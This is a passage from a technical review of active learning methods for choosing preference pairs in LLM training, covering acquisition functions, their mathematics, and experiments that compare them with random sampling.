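The follow-up also makes it harder to say which stage sets a model's values. Google DeepMind point out that when one model learns a behaviour through reinforcement learning, later models can learn it through SFT on that model's answers. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human comparisons, and Bhatia and colleagues' models probably learned its habit of declining to take sides through SFT on its answers in WildChat.

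A model can pick up values from answers that don't mention them. Liu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite preferences between the groups answer mathematics, commonsense and general-knowledge questions, then trained small student models on the answers. On questions covered in the teachers' own opinion training, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on average. Their students' scores differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, but in the same direction for every type of task.

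SFT on an earlier model's responses can pass on values that the earlier model learned from comparisons. In an experiment that compares the stages of one model's training, these values appear as effects of SFT. The response pairs used to train GPT-3.5 could therefore still influence a new model's stances, even if the new model's own preference training hardly changes them.

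## How do active learning methods choose pairs?

Models' stances shifted most when pairs contrasted opposite positions on topics that researchers had picked in advance. Active learning methods don't need a list of topics, because they choose pairs based on what a model has learned so far. Methods differ in which pairs they count as informative, and this determines which distinctions labelers judge.

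### The loop

Most methods repeat five steps: generate candidate pairs, score each pair by how much the model would learn from its label, select the highest-scoring pairs, collect labels, and retrain. Researchers call the scoring rule an acquisition function.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, built such a loop around DPO. In each round, they drew a random batch of prompts, and the latest version of the model wrote two responses to each. An acquisition function ranked the pairs, and GPT-4 labeled the top ones. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the labels collected so far. The loop stopped when the labeling budget ran out.

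An acquisition function can only select pairs from the candidate responses it is given. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 responses to each prompt, which gives 4,950 possible pairs. Even with 100 candidates, a kind of response that a model writes once in 1,000 attempts would appear for only about one prompt in ten.

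### Entropy and information gain

Suppose a developer has trained two reward models on the same labels, with different random starting values, and considers each equally likely to be right. For three new pairs, they predict these chances that a labeler will prefer the first response:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the two entropies | Information gain |
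|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Shared mistake | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

In the last pair, labelers would in fact nearly always prefer the second response, so both models are wrong.

The simplest acquisition function is predictive entropy, which measures how hard a label is to predict. For a predicted probability $p$, it is

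$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. The entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ can't distinguish the toss-up from the disputed pair. If the toss-up is two wordings of the same answer, its label would be close to random. But a label on the disputed pair would show which model is more likely to be right.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separate the two cases by computing the expected information gain. With $K$ models that predict $p_1, \dots, p_K$, it is

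$$U = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k)$$

The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. This leaves epistemic uncertainty, the part that more labels could remove. A label on the disputed pair changes the odds between the two models from 1:1 to 9:1, while a label on either of the other pairs leaves the odds at 1:1, whichever response the labeler picks.

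This rule can also find the comparison missing from the earlier example of candour and brevity. The candour and brevity explanations make the same prediction for a short, frank response against a long, evasive one, so another such pair has no information gain. For a long, frank response against a short, evasive one, the candour explanation predicts a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the frank response, while the brevity explanation predicts 27%, so the pair has an information gain of 0.16 bits.

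### From robots to language models

Much of this work began in robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare two ways of driving a simulated car. They chose each comparison to rule out as much as possible of the space of reward functions that could still be right. The expected volume ruled out by a pair is proportional to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so this rule also gives the toss-up and the disputed pair the same score.

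In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that showing a person two identical options maximises this quantity, although the answer reveals nothing. Their example is a robot that asks whether someone would like it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They proposed information gain instead, which favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

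Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained an ensemble, a set of reward models fitted to different random samples of the same labels. People compared clips of one to two seconds from simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers selected the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions had the highest variance:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

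This is 0.16 for the disputed pair and zero for the other two. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and thought the choice should ideally depend on the expected value of the information.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) applied ensembles to language models that summarise text. Several methods for chatbots followed in 2024, including those of Muldrew et al. and Dwaracherla et al.

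### Learning weights, predicting winners or changing the policy

If a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, a developer can calculate what a pair would add without an ensemble. As Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, D-optimal design chooses a set of pairs $Q$ to maximise

$$\log\det \sum_{q\in Q} p_q(1-p_q)\,d_q d_q^{\top}$$

Here $d_q$ is again the list of feature differences in a pair. A larger determinant means that the labels confine the weights to a smaller region. Adding one pair with differences $d$ to the existing information matrix $I$ raises the logarithm by

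$$\log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,d^{\top}I^{-1}d\big)$$

In the earlier dataset of 100 pairs, the frank response was longer in only two. The increase is 0.01 if the frank response is shorter in the next pair, and 0.41 if it is longer. Labeling a pair with a longer frank response would reduce the standard error of the candour weight from 0.71 to 0.59, while labeling another pair with a shorter one would leave it almost unchanged.

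Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target if the aim is to predict which response labelers prefer in each pair. Suppose the estimated score difference is 3 ± 2 in one pair and 0.3 ± 0.8 in another. The uncertainty is larger in the first pair, but the winner is already clear because the whole interval is above zero. Their greedy rule therefore selects the pair with the largest value of

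$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated score difference}|$$

This gives −1 for the pair with the clear winner and 0.5 for the other. They compare the rule with G-optimal design, which tries to reduce the largest uncertainty about any pair. In a constructed case, each of $d$ pairs differs in its own feature, and all the score differences are 1 except for a small one, $\epsilon$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed grows as $d/\epsilon^2$ with a rule based on G-optimal design and as $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ with theirs. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

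Zhao and Jun also propose a more elaborate method with a guarantee that depends on how close the pairs in a particular dataset are to ties. It divides the labels among pairs to minimise

$$\max_q \frac{d_q^{\top}I^{-1}d_q}{(w\cdot d_q)^2}$$

where $w$ is the list of true weights, which the method estimates in rounds. Once a pair's winner is clear, it no longer affects the allocation. The confidence bound behind the guarantee doesn't allow earlier labels to influence which pairs come next, so at the end the method collects new labels on all the selected pairs and trains only on those.

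Both methods concentrate on near-ties. This makes sense if the reward model has to rank every pair correctly, but labelers may hardly care about the difference between two nearly tied responses. A small error about a strong preference could matter more to users.

A language model has no short list of features, so Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, use the gradients of the model in training instead. They select the pair with the largest value of

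$$\sqrt{(g_1-g_2)^{\top}V^{-1}(g_1-g_2)}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two responses' DPO scores, and $V$ adds up $(g_1-g_2)(g_1-g_2)^{\top}$ over the pairs selected so far. The value is large when training on the pair would change the policy in a direction that earlier pairs have hardly covered. Lin and colleagues update $V$ after every selection, even within a batch, so near-duplicates soon lose their appeal. To save memory, they compute gradients for a small set of added parameters and compress them to a few thousand numbers.

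The gradients depend on the model, so two models can need labels on different pairs. How the method handles response length also affects which distinctions get labels. Longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so the raw formula favours short ones. Lin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling every gradient to the same length. Otherwise, labelers would see fewer detailed explanations, and the labels would provide less information about when people want detail.

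### Searching for the best response

Other methods only try to find the best response to each prompt. They come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won a noisy comparison. One solution builds on Thompson sampling, a technique from 1933 which draws one plausible set of facts at random, given the evidence, and chooses the option that would be best if they were true.

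Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, do this twice to get a pair. If option $i$ has beaten option $j$ $B_{ij}$ times and lost $B_{ji}$ times, they draw a plausible value for its chance of winning from a beta distribution:

$$\theta_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(B_{ij}+1,\; B_{ji}+1)$$

For every two options, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the chance that one beats the other. The distribution centres near the observed win rate and narrows as comparisons accumulate. The algorithm draws a chance from each distribution, and the option that beats the most others in these draws becomes the first choice. It then makes new draws for every option's chance against the first choice, and the option with the highest chance becomes the opponent. The algorithm uses confidence bounds to exclude options that are unlikely to be the overall winner and opponents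 that already clearly beat the first choice.

Language models write new responses all the time, so there are no past wins to count. Dwaracherla and colleagues use an ensemble of ten small reward models instead. They pick one reward model at random and take its favourite among the 100 candidates, then do the same again:

$$i = \arg\max_n r_k(x,y_n), \qquad i' = \arg\max_n r_{k'}(x,y_n)$$

Here $k$ and $k'$ are the randomly chosen reward models. If both score the same response highest, the method redraws $k'$ up to 30 times. If every redraw gives the same result, it picks the second response at random.

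They compared this with a rule they call infomax, which selects the pair with the highest variance in the ensemble's predictions, as Christiano and colleagues did. The two rules can choose very different pairs. Suppose two reward models score four responses to a risky request as follows:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed safe advice | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Brief safe advice | 2.5 | 3.0 |
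| Polite refusal | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Lecture about the request | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Infomax selects the refusal and the lecture, because one model gives the refusal an 88% chance of winning and the other gives it 12%. Double Thompson sampling selects the two pieces of advice, because each scores highest under one of the models, although the models' predictions for this pair are much closer (62% and 38%).

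Dwaracherla and colleagues see infomax's selection of poor responses as a possible weakness, since either piece of advice would beat both of them. This reasoning holds if the model can always give advice. If it sometimes has to decline, the developer would also want to know how labelers prefer it to decline, and double Thompson sampling leaves that comparison out. Zhao and Jun raise the same concern more generally, noting that a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two wrongly.

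### Confident mistakes

Both reward models are wrong about the shared mistake, so its label could correct them both. Yet this pair has the lowest entropy of the three, and its variance and information gain are zero. That information gain is correct, because it measures only how much a label would help choose between the two models, and no label can do that when they make the same prediction. The label would still be useful for retraining, because the reward model's update rule gives a factor of 0.95 to a label that contradicts a 95% prediction, compared with 0.5 for any label on the toss-up.

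Suppose this pair compares plain medical advice with heavily hedged advice, and that the hedged answers in earlier pairs happened to be more accurate. Both models may have learned that labelers like hedging. If the pool always contains pairs with more uncertain predictions, a loop that selects by entropy, variance or information gain will never send this pair to labelers.

Gleave and Irving provide evidence that ensembles miss many errors. They trained one reward model on all the available human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on part of the data and checked whether the members disagreed most where their average prediction was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. They suspect the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

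That is especially concerning for values because reward models inherit leanings from pretraining. Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble members have even more in common because they are small networks on top of the same frozen language model. If an ensemble included the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models described earlier, its members would disagree about "Love" and "Freedom", and information gain could then select pairs that contrast the two. This approach would still miss leanings that most pretrained models share.

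Muldrew and colleagues' rule is an exception, because it looks for confident predictions. It first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's own responses, which it estimates from $N$ samples:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_n\mid x)$$

Entropy here measures how varied the model's responses are, not how hard a label is to predict. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, generates a pair of responses for each, and selects the pairs with the largest gap between the two DPO scores, $|\hat r_1 - \hat r_2|$. If either of the two reward models in the example supplied the scores, this last step would select the pair that both models get wrong.

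Muldrew and colleagues reason that DPO makes its largest updates when the policy is confidently wrong, but the update is small when the policy is confidently right. If the policy's predicted probability $p$ that labelers prefer one response is accurate, the factor that scales the update averages $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 at 50% confidence and about 0.1 at 95%. A large gap between the policy's scores for the two responses raises the average factor only if the policy is wrong about such pairs more often than it is right. Muldrew and colleagues also restart training from the original model in every round, which resets the factor to 0.5 for every pair.

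Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested the opposite rule, which selects the smallest gap and would therefore choose the toss-up. They used a separate reward model as the labeler. The policy predicted the reward model's choice only 61–63% of the time for pairs with the largest gaps, and 54–55% of the time for pairs with the smallest. So the policy was often wrong about pairs with large gaps, but not often enough to make their average update factor larger than that of a toss-up.

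The other rules may or may not reach a confident mistake:

| Rule | Choice among the three pairs | What the label is meant to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | Toss-up or disputed | Predictions of individual labels |
| Ensemble variance, information gain | Disputed | The choice between possible reward models |
| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | Depends on the confidence intervals | The predicted winner of every pair |
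| D-optimal design | Depends on the features | The weights on all features |
| ActiveDPO | Depends on the gradients | The policy's own scores |
| Double Thompson sampling | Depends on the other candidates | The best response to each prompt |

D-optimal design can select the shared mistake if the pair differs in a way that earlier pairs rarely did. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about a fifth as large as for a toss-up, so $d^{\top}I^{-1}d$ has to be more than five times as large for the pair to rank above one. ActiveDPO leaves that factor out, so it doesn't rank a pair lower just because the model is confident about it. Double Thompson sampling can find a confident mistake by chance, because it picks the second response at random when the whole ensemble agrees on a favourite. A developer could also reserve part of the budget for random pairs, which would include confident mistakes as often as the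 pool does.

### Diversity and importance

High-scoring pairs are often alike. If one question about mixing cleaning products has a high information gain, twenty rewordings of it probably do too, and a developer who selects a large batch before retraining may pay for all of them. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found that this happened with plain information gain. They add a term that rewards variety among the prompts:

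$$U + \lambda\Big[\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{m}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

Here $U$ is the information gain and $\lambda$ sets the weight on variety. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from a prompt to one of its nearest neighbours in a space where similar texts lie close together, and $m$ is the number of dimensions in that space. $n(x)$ is the number of already selected prompts within that neighbour's distance, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt therefore scores higher if few others resemble it and lower once the method has selected its neighbours. The method can update $n(x)$ after every selection without retraining.

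This spreads the labels over more subjects, but the added term doesn't depend on the responses, so a batch could cover a thousand subjects and compare two evasive answers on each. ActiveDPO's matrix $V$ is closer to what a developer would need, because it tracks the difference between the two responses. But it measures variety by the effect on the model's parameters, which may not match the differences people care about.

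None of these rules favours a distinction because it is important. Under D-optimal design, a developer can't even emphasise candour by multiplying that feature by ten, since rescaling a feature doesn't change which set of pairs has the largest determinant. Houlsby and colleagues offer a possible starting point. They divide the unknown quantities into those of interest, $w^+$, and the rest, $w^-$, and count only information about the first group:

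$$h\big(\mathbb{E}_{w^+,w^-}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{w^+}\Big[h\big(\mathbb{E}_{w^-\mid w^+}[p]\big)\Big]$$

The two reward models might agree about candour and disagree about the disputed pair only because of its bulleted lists. In that case, the pair's information gain would fall from 0.53 bits to zero if candour were the only quantity of interest. Houlsby and colleagues devised this approach for the technical settings of a statistical model. To apply it to values, someone would have to decide which values count and find where a large network represents them.

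### Which labelers, and whose disagreement?

Active selection changes how often each pair appears, which can change the result when labelers disagree. In the earlier political example, with all three comparisons equally common, the fitted scores give the balanced answer a 63% chance of beating the partisan one, although most labelers prefer the partisan one. The other two comparisons have clearer favourites, so a rule that selects by entropy will keep pairing the partisan answer with the balanced one. Once that comparison is more than 4.5 times as common as each of the others, the partisan answer has the highest score. A rule that selects by information gain would instead move on to other pairs when all the reward models predict a nearly even split, whether the split reflects indifference or a deep conflict of values.

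Some methods choose the labeler as well as the pair. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a model in which labeler $j$ has a reliability $b_j$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,j)=\sigma\big(b_j\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

A labeler with a reliability of zero chooses at random. The information in a label is proportional to $b_j^2\,p(1-p)$, where $b_j$ is the labeler's reliability and $p$ is the probability that they choose one response over the other. When two responses have equal scores, a labeler with a reliability of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a reliability of 1. When the scores differ by 3, the less reliable labeler provides over four times as much, because the more reliable labeler's choice is almost certain. An efficient design would therefore tend to send near-ties to the most reliable labelers and clearer comparisons to the rest. Liu, Shi and Sun developed a method that selects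 pairs and labelers together by D-optimal design. It lets reliability vary with the kind of prompt, since someone may judge medical answers well and code badly.

The model assumes that everyone shares the same underlying scores. If most labelers prefer frank answers and a few consistently prefer gentle ones, the model can only represent the minority's choices as poor reliability. The method would then send those people fewer close comparisons, where their labels could have changed the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun note that a developer first has to decide whether to estimate an average preference, a group's preference or an individual's.

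## Does active selection beat random sampling?

Every acquisition function comes with an argument that its pairs will teach a model more than random pairs would. Experiments support this argument for only some functions, and a function that does well in one set-up can do badly in another.

Active selection did not reliably beat random sampling in early experiments. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared the two on simulated robots and Atari games, with mixed results. On some tasks, choosing the pairs for which their ensemble's predictions varied most made performance worse. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble did no better than random selection at choosing comparisons to train a reward model for summaries, which they attributed to the ensemble's poor uncertainty estimates. Newer experiments use different ensembles, larger pools of candidate responses and other ways of training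 the policy, all of which affect whether active selection does better than random sampling.

### Pairs from 30 different models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules on the same prompts. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Each rule picked two of the 30 answers to each prompt, and an AI judge (Qwen 3 235B) rated both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The answer with the higher average became the chosen response. The active rules relied on an ensemble of 20 small reward models, which the researchers updated after every 64 prompts.

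They used each of the resulting datasets to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The DPO score averages four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and an AI judge's overall preference (AlpacaEval 2). The reward-model score comes from RewardBench 2. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the gains over the starting model for five of the rules:

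| Rule | Average rating of chosen response | Average rating of rejected response | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The last two rules are new. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for every response and takes the response with the highest, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB works with the top and bottom of each response's range of plausible scores, $\overline r$ and $\underline r$, and picks the pair with the largest value of

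$$\sigma\big(\overline r(x,y_1) - \underline r(x,y_2)\big)$$

This is the chance that the first response wins if it is as good as it could plausibly be and the second is as bad as it could plausibly be. For example, suppose the ensemble gives four responses these ranges:

| Response | Range of plausible scores |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Very good | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Unpredictable | −1.5 to 1.5 |
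| Poor | −2.5 to −1.5 |

Double Thompson sampling tries to pick the best response twice, so it nearly always pairs the excellent response with the very good one. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is least certain. Here it pairs the unpredictable response with the poor one, because the unpredictable response's chance of winning could be anywhere from 50% to 98%. DeltaUCB pairs the excellent response with the poor one, and DRTS does the same seven times in eight.

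The judge's ratings show the same pattern. InfoMax mostly selected small, older models, which sometimes write an excellent answer but often fail. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as it is designed to, but usually paired them with each other. Dueling bandit methods count every weak option they show as a loss, because in many applications someone has to put up with it. In training data, however, a weak response is useful because DPO trains the model away from it. When both responses are excellent, the label reflects little more than the judge's taste.

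Most of the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB could come from the wide quality gap between the two responses they pair, rather than from their use of uncertainty. When the judge rated all 30 answers and the researchers paired the best with the worst, the gains were +0.111 for the DPO-trained model and +0.318 for the reward model, similar to those from DRTS and DeltaUCB. Always pairing a response from Qwen 3's 32B model with one from its 0.6B model, without any labels, gave the largest DPO gain (+0.137) but a much smaller reward-model gain (+0.100). DRTS and DeltaUCB find a wide gap with two ratings per prompt instead of 30. None of the nine rules pairs the ensemble's highest-scoring response with its lowest-scoring one, so the experiment can't show how much the uncertainty estimates contribute.

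The advantage of active selection for DPO is robust. Over five repeated runs, the average gain was +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB. On three other prompt collections, both rules gained at least twice as much as random pairs. The advantage also doesn't depend on AlpacaEval 2, where the differences were largest. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random selection.

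The advantage for reward models is much less certain. In the five repeated runs, the average gains from active selection were +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the +0.278 from random pairs. Tuning may have inflated the higher figures in the table, because Melikidze and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of ensemble settings for each active rule and kept the one that did best on the benchmark, while random selection had no settings to tune.

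Random pairs also came close to the new rules when the researchers replaced DPO with SimPO or with IPO, another method that trains on pairs directly:

| Training method | Random | Double Thompson sampling | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.023 | +0.127 | +0.120 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.128 | +0.158 | +0.126 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.103 | +0.181 | +0.175 |

With SimPO, DRTS beats random selection by no more than the usual variation between training runs. But random selection needed a large dataset to come that close, so the new rules still reduced the number of labels needed. The reduction was greatest with DPO, where training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either new rule gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs.

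These rules save labels but not computing. A model has to generate 30 responses to each prompt before a rule can choose among them. In this experiment, generating the responses took about 600 GPU hours, compared with 32 for the selection loop.

### Pairs from a single policy

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion about active selection when each model wrote its own candidates. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs throughout training. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and the labelers in different runs were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. They tested only one active method, Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which first selects prompts that get varied responses and then chooses the pairs with the largest gap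 between the policy's own scores.

AI judges compared each trained model's answers with those of its SFT version. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, labeler and model. Some differences were large. With GPT-5-mini as the labeler on harmlessness prompts, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with active selection. With GPT-5 on UltraFeedback prompts, Qwen2.5-7B had a win rate of 55% with random pairs and 49% with active selection, which is no improvement over its SFT version.

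Active selection also took 20 times as long per cycle, at 181 seconds instead of 9, because it had to generate and score extra candidates. The extra time would matter less with human labelers, whose time is expensive, but only if active selection reduced the number of labels needed, which it didn't do here.

Active selection did prevent some failures. On harmlessness prompts with random pairs, Gemma-2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 points with another. With active selection, it hardly changed. Each average covers only three runs, and the results varied so much that one or two collapsed runs probably account for the whole drop. Active selection also didn't prevent every failure. On UltraFeedback prompts with a third reward model, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with both methods, and in another test Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points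 with active selection but not with random pairs.

Muldrew and colleagues' rule and DRTS both favor pairs with a wide gap between the two responses, so that preference alone can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded. The pool of candidates is a more likely reason. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to their 15 largest models, its DPO gain fell from +0.112 to +0.017, less than the gain from random pairs drawn from all 30 models. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models gave +0.090. Responses from a single policy are probably even more alike than those of 15 large models, so any rule would have few contrasting pairs to select.

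The two rules also measured the gap differently. DRTS used separate reward models built on an already strong one. Muldrew and colleagues' rule used the policy's own scores, which predicted the labeler's choices poorly in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

### Separate pairs for the reward model and the policy

Active selection can benefit a single policy in other circumstances. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, uncertainty-guided selection improved reward models, but the language model stayed fixed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same Google DeepMind researchers, also trained the policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels.

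The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the method selected the pair on which 100 small reward models disagreed most about the winner. A larger reward model, trained on real human choices, simulated the labelers. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The small models disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would use some of its labels on pairs like the first, where both responses give the same answer.

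With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Part of that tenfold saving comes from learning online, because the offline method collected every label on the original model's responses. The fairer baseline, an online version that showed labelers two of the 16 responses at random, also did much better than offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and active selection each bring enormous gains, but they don't say how many labels selection saves by itself. They also project a thousandfold saving, with a million labels matching a billion offline, by extending two fitted curves far beyond the data.

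InfoMax also selects for uncertainty, yet it produced poor data for DPO, probably because Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy on the same pairs that the judge had compared. Comparing two mediocre answers can reduce uncertainty about the scores but still give the policy little worth imitating. Asghari and colleagues instead use the labels on uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then train the policy mostly on other pairs, including clearer ones such as the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.

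*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) divides the work similarly. Each member of its ensemble votes for the best of 20 responses from the policy. If the votes are split, a labeler compares two of the responses. If the members largely agree, the ensemble itself labels the pair it is most confident about, and only the policy trains on that label.

At equal budgets of up to 30,000 labels from a simulated labeler, this method did better than online DPO with random pairs on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. But the policy also trained on labels from the ensemble, which didn't count towards the budget, so the result doesn't show how much choosing pairs well helped. A test with an 8-billion-parameter model was run only once.

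### When the goal is a good reward model

Random selection is harder to beat when the labels are used only to train a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute its good results on RewardBench 2 to the diversity of random pairs, which seems to matter more for training a reward model than a wide gap in quality between the two responses.

Some active rules do beat random sampling. Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on HH-RLHF with a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a trainable output layer. Across 50 runs, reward models trained on the pairs it selected predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained on pairs selected at random or by four other active rules. D-optimal design started well but improved little afterward, while plain uncertainty sampling started slowly and then caught up. The greedy rule's reward models were also better at picking the best of eight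 responses, as scored by two larger reward models, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A simulation with known preferences shows how active selection can do worse than random sampling. It had 60 pairs with clear winners, which differed in many directions, and 40 near-ties, which all differed along one direction. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the near-ties, so the model learned little about the other directions and did much worse than with any other method. In real data, the near-ties might mostly concern tone. The reward model would then learn a lot about tone and little about candour, even if labelers strongly preferred candour.

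Zhao and Jun do not establish to what extent a better reward model leads to a better policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, analyze the policy directly. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs only through a single information matrix. Their method therefore concentrates labels on the uncertainties that would most harm the final policy, whereas D-optimal design tries to reduce uncertainty about all the weights.

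The method selects all the pairs before any labels arrive, which suits developers who send comparisons to labelers in large batches. Han and colleagues report that it made better use of labels than common selection rules on IMDb film reviews and on HH-RLHF. For online training, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some methods that favour potentially excellent responses explore inefficiently. It proposes targeting uncertainty about the score differences that matter most for improving the policy. The proofs cover a simplified problem without prompts.

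### Have the uncertainty estimates improved?

Researchers have fixed some of the problems with ensembles since Gleave and Irving's null result. One problem arises because the Bradley–Terry model's prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose one ensemble member scores two responses at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 1 and 0. Both give the first response a 73% chance of being preferred. But their scores for each response differ by 4, so a rule that measures uncertainty one response at a time would treat both responses as highly uncertain.

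*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes correcting for constant differences between ensemble members' scores as crucial and often overlooked. Melikidze and colleagues add a penalty that keeps every member's scores centred near zero. A second penalty keeps each member close to its own random starting point, so that the members don't all converge on the same answer. Asghari and colleagues instead measure how much the members disagree about which response wins, so any constant difference between their scores cancels.

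In both experiments, though, the members are still small networks on top of one shared language model, so the problem of shared mistakes remains.

### What the scores leave out

Nearly all these results concern general qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction-following. RewardBench 2 includes a safety section, but Melikidze and colleagues report only the overall score when they compare the rules.

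Asghari and colleagues rely on win rates, which can rise even as responses get much worse. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B's responses kept getting shorter until all 16 in a sample were blank, while its win rate rose above 70%.

None of these experiments were designed to compare the stances of models trained on random and on actively selected pairs. The rules that score highest on quality might even be the least able to reveal preferences about values. Suppose two excellent answers take opposite sides on immigration and a third answer is incoherent. DRTS and DeltaUCB would pair one of the excellent answers with the incoherent one, so labelers would never choose between the two sides. Double Thompson sampling, which produced some of the weakest data for DPO, would pair the two excellent answers. An AI judge that rates general quality would have little basis for choosing between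 them, but a person could choose based on their views on immigration.

Singhal and colleagues use a filter that could have a similar effect. They drop pairs when the ensemble members' predictions are close to even, roughly between 29% and 71%, because they consider such comparisons inherently ambiguous. But labels can also split evenly because people hold different values. In the earlier political example, 55% of labelers prefer the partisan answer to the balanced one. Once the ensemble had learned this, the filter would drop that comparison, so labelers would no longer see it.

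## How different should the two responses be?

Most research on training policies favours wide gaps between the two responses, while the theory of reward learning often favours narrow ones. Singhal and colleagues drop near-even comparisons because they consider them ambiguous, whereas Zhao and Jun use most of their labels on near-ties for the same reason.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "different". The quality gap between two responses is the difference in their scores. The distance between them is how much they differ in wording, style and content, so two responses with the same score can still be far apart.

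### Near-ties on the logistic curve

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(z)$ when its score is higher by $z$. The slope of this curve, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is also the information one label gives about $z$.

| Quality gap $z$ | Chance that the better response wins | Slope: information about the gap | Information about a feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
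| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4.0 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |

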